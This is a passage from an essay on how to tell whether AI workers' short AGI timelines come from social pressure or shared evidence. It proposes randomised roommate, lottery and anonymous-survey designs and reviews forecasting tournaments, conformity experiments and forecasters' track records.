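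Those two results are compatible because if a liberal and a conservative move towards each other by the same amount, both have been influenced but their average stays the same. Roommates in a Berkeley house could likewise affect each other's timelines without widening the gap with Toronto. Influence would widen the gap only if newcomers lived and worked with people who expect AGI sooner than they do, and moved towards those people's views more than those people moved towards theirs.

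The effect of a roommate also depends on which outcome is measured. *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (Sacerdote, 2001) studied students at Dartmouth College, which randomly assigned roommates among students of the same sex who had given similar answers about habits such as smoking. For each additional point in a roommate's first-year grade average, a student's own average was about a tenth of a point higher. Roommates also affected whether students joined fraternities and sororities, but not which subject they majored in. An AGI timeline could resemble either a social choice, like joining a fraternity, or a career decision, like choosing a major. Roommates can also affect opinions about policy. *Empathy or Antipathy?* (Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues, 2006) found that white students who were randomly assigned Black roommates were more likely to support affirmative action.

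These analogies come from students in their late teens, and engineers in their thirties may be harder to sway. On the other hand, students don't usually choose a university because of what they expect their roommates to believe, and they may be less willing to defer to one another than a newcomer is to defer to a senior researcher.

A fellowship that houses its participants could run its own version. It would ask everyone for a forecast before arrival, assign rooms by lot and ask again at the end. The researcher would then estimate

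*y*ᵢ₁ = *a* + *by*ᵢ₀ + *cy*ⱼ₀ + *e*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ₀ and *y*ᵢ₁ are a fellow's log forecasts before and after, *y*ⱼ₀ is her roommate's before they met, *a* is a constant, *b* is how far her earlier forecast carries over, and *e*ᵢ is everything else. The coefficient *c* measures the roommate's effect. Using the roommate's earlier forecast avoids the reflection problem, because two people who haven't met can't yet have influenced each other. If *c* is 0.1, a roommate who expected AGI in 6 years instead of 16 would shorten the fellow's own timeline by about 9%.

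With a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later forecasts, the study would need about 280 fellows, more than two MATS cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If *c* is 0.05, it would need about 1,130. It would need still more if the programme had already selected people with similar timelines, because few fellows would then get a roommate who disagreed with them.

A fellow's city, pay, employer and access to models don't depend on which roommate she is randomly assigned, so this design comes much closer than a visa lottery to isolating social influence. But a roommate who expects AGI soon may also know more about AI or have friends at a lab. The coefficient measures the effect of living with that kind of person, which may differ from the effect of hearing the roommate's forecast.

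### Desks, teams and judges

Companies could do the same with desks or teams. A lab might randomly assign new engineers who are equally suited to several teams. Team assignment is a stronger treatment than desk assignment because teammates spend their days on the same problems. But it also changes the engineers' work, which makes the influence of peers harder to isolate. For example, one team may use a powerful unreleased model while another maintains the payroll system. Desk assignment does not change the work, but neighbours who rarely talk may have little influence on each other's opinions.

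Spillovers, in which one person's treatment affects others in the study, are a problem for both. Suppose a fellow's roommate lowers her log forecast by 0.10, and she in turn lowers everyone else's by 0.04. The comparison will show a difference of only 0.06. If the whole building comes to share the same outlook, the difference could be close to zero even though living there has changed everyone's mind. Sacerdote found that influence on grades stayed within the room, while influence on joining fraternities and sororities extended to the whole dormitory. A study of timelines should therefore randomise whole houses or floors as well as rooms, if it has enough of them.

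*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) studied a more intensive exposure, a two-week economics course that almost half of US federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. After the course, these judges used more economic language in their opinions, reached more conservative verdicts in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer criminal sentences.

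Judges chose whether to attend the course, so attendance was not random. Courts did assign cases more or less at random, so the judges who attended did not simply receive different cases. Ash and colleagues compared judges' decisions before and after the course. This resembles a mover design and has a similar weakness, because a judge may have signed up when her views were already changing. Still, the study suggests that a two-week course can change how experienced professionals make important decisions. It also used rulings and sentences, which are harder to adjust to please a researcher than answers to a questionnaire. A study of AI workers could similarly record whether people change jobs, stop saving for retirement or bet on their forecasts.

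### Consent and confidentiality

Researchers should get entrants' consent to be studied, even though the government runs the H-1B lottery anyway. Entrants have reason to be wary, because an H-1B worker's right to stay in the country depends on her job. If a file linking her immigration status to her doubts about her employer's goals leaked, it could hurt her. As in the survey of several cities, an outside team should collect the answers, and for this study the team should also be independent of the government.

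Fellowships and companies also need consent to randomise rooms or teams, and people must be able to refuse without harming their chances. A fellow who hopes for a full-time offer may give the forecast she thinks the company wants, so no one involved in hiring should see individual answers. Anonymity is difficult in small groups, since even the average for a house of six can reveal who the sceptic is.

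Telling participants exactly what the study is about could change the result. Someone who knows that researchers are watching whether she adopts her roommate's opinions may resist changing her mind. The researchers could tell participants that rooms are assigned at random and that they will be asked about many opinions, include the AGI question among them, and explain the full purpose at the end, when participants can still withdraw their answers.

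The table sets these designs beside the ones that don't rely on chance. The numbers come from the invented examples.

| Design | What chance decides | Main assumption | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of several cities | Nothing | None about causes, because it measures only the gap | Quick, with about 390 people per city for a ten-point gap |
| Repeated survey of who knows whom | Nothing | No unmeasured trait affects both friendships and forecasts | Possible within one company, but the assumption is hard to believe |
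| Mover design | Nothing | Movers would have changed as similar stayers did | Takes years and about 256 movers |
| H-1B lottery | Who may take a capped H-1B job | Winning affects forecasts only through living in the Bay Area | About 1,024 people per group, and rules that keep changing |
| Fellowship cut-off | Nearly, which borderline applicants get in | People just above and below the line are alike | Too few applicants unless programmes pool their records |
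| Lottery for borderline applicants | Which of them get in | Losers don't find another way in so often that the groups barely differ | Cheap, but needs a willing programme and many rounds |
| Random placement in Berkeley or London | The city | Work, mentors and models are the same at both sites | Needs a programme with two sites and flexible fellows |
| Random roommates or desks | Whose company a person gets | Influence stays mostly within the room or between neighbours | The easiest to randomise, with about 280 people for a modest effect |

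## Telling shared evidence from social pressure

Suppose one of these studies finds that living in San Francisco makes the average newcomer expect AGI three years sooner. One newcomer's forecast may have changed because she learned something from months of using a model that nobody outside her company had seen. It may also have changed because she noticed colleagues rolling their eyes at anyone who says 2050. Both influences would count towards the place effect, but only the first gives an outsider a reason to change his own forecast.

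Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people treat others' views as evidence, from normative influence, in which people go along with others to be accepted. The same remark can have both effects. If three engineers who have used a new model predict AGI in 2029, a colleague who hasn't used it should take their forecast seriously, but she may also find it awkward to tell them they are wrong.

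### Evidence without opinions, and opinions without evidence

An experiment could test the effects of shared evidence and social pressure separately. A researcher might recruit 400 engineers in Toronto and randomly assign them to four groups. One group spends a week working alone with an unreleased model. Another sees an accurate list of when lab employees expect AGI, with no names or reasons. A third group does both, and the fourth does neither.

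Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model alone brings people's expected AGI dates forward by two years and the list alone by one, compared with the group that got neither. The group that got both is the most informative. If its dates move by three years, the two effects add up. If they move by only two, people learned nothing from the list that they hadn't learned from the model, so those who saw only the list were sensibly using it as a substitute for evidence. If they move by five, the opinions changed how people interpreted the model, perhaps by persuading them that one impressive week was part of a trend.

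Participants should bring their own tasks, because a lab that picks the tasks could pick the ones its model does best. If a lab refuses to give 200 outsiders early access, the researcher could use a new model on the day of its public release. Because participants would lose nothing by ignoring the list, the experiment would measure deference to other people's forecasts but not the pressure to agree with them.

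### Private answers and public ones

In the classic experiments on social pressure, from the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. The students agreed with the actors about a third of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made a mistake. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people for *The power of social influence* (2023) and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid for correct answers, it fell to 25%. When they used political statements instead of lines, the conformity rate was 38%.

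Conformity depends on who is listening and whether anyone else dissents. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people who answered anonymously from separate booths conformed less than people who answered face to face, though they still conformed. Asch found that one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to about a quarter of its usual level. An engineer in San Francisco may therefore find it easier to say that AGI will arrive in 2036 now that Karpathy has publicly said something similar.

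These experiments do not show how much conformity to expect at an AI lab. The actors were strangers with no influence over the participants' careers. On the other hand, the participants could see for themselves which line was longer. An engineer cannot see when AGI will arrive, so she has more reason to rely on her colleagues.

A lab could test for social pressure by asking all its staff when they expect AGI. It would let a random half answer anonymously and tell the other half, truthfully, that their team will see their answers. If 30% of the anonymous group and 15% of the other group gave a date after 2036, about half of the staff who expect AGI after 2036 would be hiding that view from their colleagues.

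Staff may not trust a promise of anonymity. Randomised response is a method that protects them even if the answers leak. Each person privately tosses a coin and says "yes" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she truthfully answers whether she expects AGI after 2036. Nobody can tell what any single "yes" means, but if *p* is the true share who expect AGI after 2036, the share who say "yes" should be

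½ + ½*p*

If 65% say "yes", *p* is 30%. The coin adds noise, so an estimate of this share needs more than four times as many people to be as precise as one from direct answers.

Private answers reveal only the social pressure that people notice and privately resist. A newcomer who has heard one side of the argument for a year may give the same date for AGI in public and in private because she has come to believe it.

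### Who has the model, and who has friends with it

A lab that cannot give everyone a new model at once could randomly choose half the staff to get it in January and give it to the rest in March. At the end of February, a researcher would compare the two groups' forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If only the early group's forecasts have changed, the model itself probably caused the change.

The late group will hear about the model from friends, which makes a second comparison possible. Suppose two people in the late group each listed four friends before the draw, and by luck three of the first person's friends got early access and none of the second person's did. If people like the first change their predicted AGI dates more than people like the second, the friends' access must have caused the difference. Homophily cannot explain it, because the draw decides which of a person's chosen friends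 get the model early.

The friends might have passed on facts about the model or only their excitement. To find out which, the researcher could ask the late group to predict how the model will do on a set of tasks. Those who learned facts should predict its failures as well as its successes, while those who only came to share their friends' excitement will probably expect it to do well on everything.

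### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether forecasters who disagreed could persuade one another. Hadshar says 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few of them changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

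At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The groups also disagreed about when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a particular Atari game. The experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

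In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to do when nobody will score a forecast for decades. Karger and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This could happen if they mostly talked to people who shared their worries, though people often assume others agree with them even when they don't have such like-minded company. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup.

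A survey after the tournament, without its incentives or teamwork, gives a rough idea of how much they had affected people's answers. It asked again for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Superforecasters gave a median of 3%, almost the same as their 2.75% in the tournament. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only 10 experts had answered during the tournament and 58 answered afterwards, so the fall may reflect who replied.

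### Eight weeks of closer argument

Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The other eleven were concerned about this risk. The sceptics read arguments for AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views.

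The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap between the medians by about a fifth, but discussion probably caused only part of that. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo.

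Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the concerned group expected by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450. The study is therefore better evidence that people hold on to their views about risk than that they hold on to their AGI dates.

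For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to be informational than normative influence, because a respected peer who changes her mind has probably seen something new. They left separating the two to later research.

### Strangers and friends

Years in San Francisco could still have a substantial effect on people's forecasts, despite these studies' findings. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that often took more than a week. Another said strong team identities made people stubborn. A newcomer to a lab who expects AGI in 2050 may have no allies there, whereas each side in the later collaboration had ten.

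Small effects can also build up over time. Suppose conversation closes 2% of the remaining gap between a newcomer's views and her colleagues' each month (an invented rate). It would close about 4% of the gap in two months, which a study of 22 people could easily miss, but 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, in five years.

People who already have a considered view may also be unusually hard to influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an evening at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation. Afterward, the audience's median probability of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The shift was smaller among people who already knew more about the subject. People who come to hear about AI risk are not typical, and some of the change may not have lasted. But an accountant who joins a lab with no firm view of AGI may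 be more like that audience than like the tournament's experts.

Even so, 80 hours of careful reading and argument is more time than many friends ever spend on a disagreement about AI. If it barely moved the sceptics, anyone who thinks San Francisco changes people's minds should probably look for causes other than the arguments, such as trust, repetition, social pressure or first-hand evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked whether more time and meetings in person would make such collaborations more successful. A study that tested this would come closer to measuring how friends influence each other's forecasts.

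### What lab staff see at work

Lab staff have a lot of first-hand evidence. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase did not come only from more productive people using the tools more. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A new employee could see this in her first month without asking anyone when they expect AGI.

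Some of the evidence reaches insiders first. According to Williams, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself had probably caused most of the speedup. Staff who used each model before its release could have noticed the change months earlier.

The Anthropic survey offers indirect support for learning. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among staff and US workers. According to the Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Sacher and colleagues doubt that the two groups have different theories of the labour market, which fits their view that the gap comes from experience. The similarity between the groups counts against the idea that staff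 have absorbed a company doctrine about jobs. It does not explain why staff expect AI to do so much of their work, which their coworkers could also have influenced.

Experience can be misleading too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic staff estimated on average that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. A METR study of other programmers had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff also had newer models. Even so, Lifland and colleagues think the staff probably overestimate, and Kokotajlo's median estimate of the true speed-up is two times.

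A researcher could time engineers in San Francisco and Toronto on similar tasks with and without AI, and ask them to estimate how much time AI saved them. If the San Francisco engineers save more time, they have better evidence. If they save the same amount but believe they save more, their colleagues' enthusiasm may have affected how they remember their own work.

### Forecasters who show their reasons

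Stated reasons make it easier to see what changed someone's mind. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The subtitle, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", refers to earlier revisions towards later dates.

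They made the change partly because new models had kept up a fast trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and both men now thought this length was doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length needed for full automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An outsider can check the measurements but not whether he was right to be so impressed. The group also gave a little weight to the views of some company researchers who expected automation sooner than they did, while noting that many others expected it later.

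Social pressure that always rewards earlier dates does not easily explain forecasts being revised both earlier and later. Such revisions are weaker evidence against deference, because a whole community can revise its forecasts together, first one way and then the other.

The August update includes a simple model that makes it possible to estimate the effect of deference on one forecast. In the model, the speed-up from AI, minus one, keeps doubling until the speed-up reaches 20. From Kokotajlo's starting point of 2, this quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. Staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used 5, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The model gives a date of November 2027 with 3.6 months and May 2028 with 5, so listening to respected colleagues made this forecast about six months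 later.

### Track records

If people in San Francisco have learned something real, they should become better at predicting what AI will do next. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did win gold, so both groups scored badly, with (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters and about 0.84 for the experts.

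The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known. On four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. That seems to favour people who are close to the technology. But experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, where optimism was a mistake. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

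The comparison suggests that some of the AI experts' advantage could have come from ordinary enthusiasm for their own field, in years when that field happened to move quickly. It does not show that any one person was too optimistic about everything, because it compares different experts.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared more recent forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who took what the leaders predicted for the next six months and expected it in six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics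 benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% in September 2026.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Eric Schmidt had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". On this question, at least, the San Francisco Consensus was more accurate than Marcus.

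Todd has long argued that AGI may come soon, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, though he also listed his own misses. His questions are also related. AI that improves quickly at mathematics will probably improve quickly at programming and earn more money, so a forecaster who was right about the overall pace would look right on every question. Several correct answers may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

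### Why a good record does not settle the AGI date

Someone can predict next year's benchmarks well and still be wrong about AGI. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Participants in the adversarial collaboration searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the two sides closer, but one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Both results concern catastrophe, and AGI dates are more closely related to what benchmarks measure, but the results are still a reason not to assume that skill at one kind of forecast carries over to another.

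METR's data can lead forecasters to similar or very different dates for AGI, depending on what they think AGI requires. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, going from one-year tasks to three-year tasks takes about six months (log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6). Two forecasters who choose different lengths as the threshold for full automation of coding will therefore give fairly similar dates. But Lifland and colleagues write that it is unclear whether any finite length would be enough. A forecaster who thinks that AGI also needs something these tasks don't test could predict every future data point correctly and still expect AGI decades later.

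Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. A sceptic who underestimated progress on benchmarks but expected the economy to change slowly has so far been right about the economy.

People who dismissed San Francisco's forecasts as hype in 2025 would have done worse on most of Todd's questions than people who believed the forecasts but expected them to come true later. This makes an AGI date that depends on continued rapid progress somewhat more credible now than it was then. The remaining doubt is mainly about what that progress will lead to.

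### How much a consensus is worth

Suppose 300 engineers in San Francisco all expect AGI soon. If each had a separate source of error, the errors would mostly cancel out in the average. If they listen to the same podcasts and use the same models, they will tend to be wrong together. When every pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* opinions is only as precise as the average of

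*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. This is the same correction that raised the number of movers needed when they joined the same teams. With 300 engineers and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 300/90.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of opinions out of 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |

Nobody has measured how correlated the engineers' errors are, but the table shows that even a small correlation matters. If their typical forecast is 8 years and individual errors in log forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.8, the range within one standard error is about 7.6 to 8.4 years when the errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 widens the range to about 5.2 to 12.4 years.

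Even when engineers agree because of shared evidence rather than social pressure, their opinions are not independent. If 300 engineers have all watched the same model do well on the same tasks, they have, in a sense, made one observation. It may be worth more than hundreds of guesses by people who have never used the model, but if the tasks were unrepresentative, it will have misled all 300. An outsider would learn more from seeing the model's results than from hearing how many engineers they convinced.

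Selection on optimism creates a bias that surveying more people can't remove. In the earlier invented example, the wider pool expected AGI in 20 years and the people who moved expected it in 8.8. If 20 was right, a survey of 30,000 movers would still give 8.8, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If the movers were selected for judgement instead, 8.8 could be the more accurate forecast, and an analyst who adjusted it back to 20 would discard the movers' knowledge.

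Social pressure can make errors both correlated and biased. If colleagues privately expect AGI in 11 years on average but say 8 at lunch, listening to more lunch conversations will not reveal their private estimates, though an anonymous survey might. If newcomers have come to believe the 8-year figure, even an anonymous survey will not help, and the researcher would need to ask people who formed their views elsewhere.

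Such people also add more independent information than additional engineers in San Francisco would. If engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, surveying 300 more in San Francisco would raise the effective number of opinions only from 3.31 to 3.32. Surveying 300 in a second city would double it to 6.6, if their errors were equally correlated with each other but uncorrelated with those in San Francisco. In practice the gain would be smaller, because engineers everywhere read much of the same news and so would share some errors.
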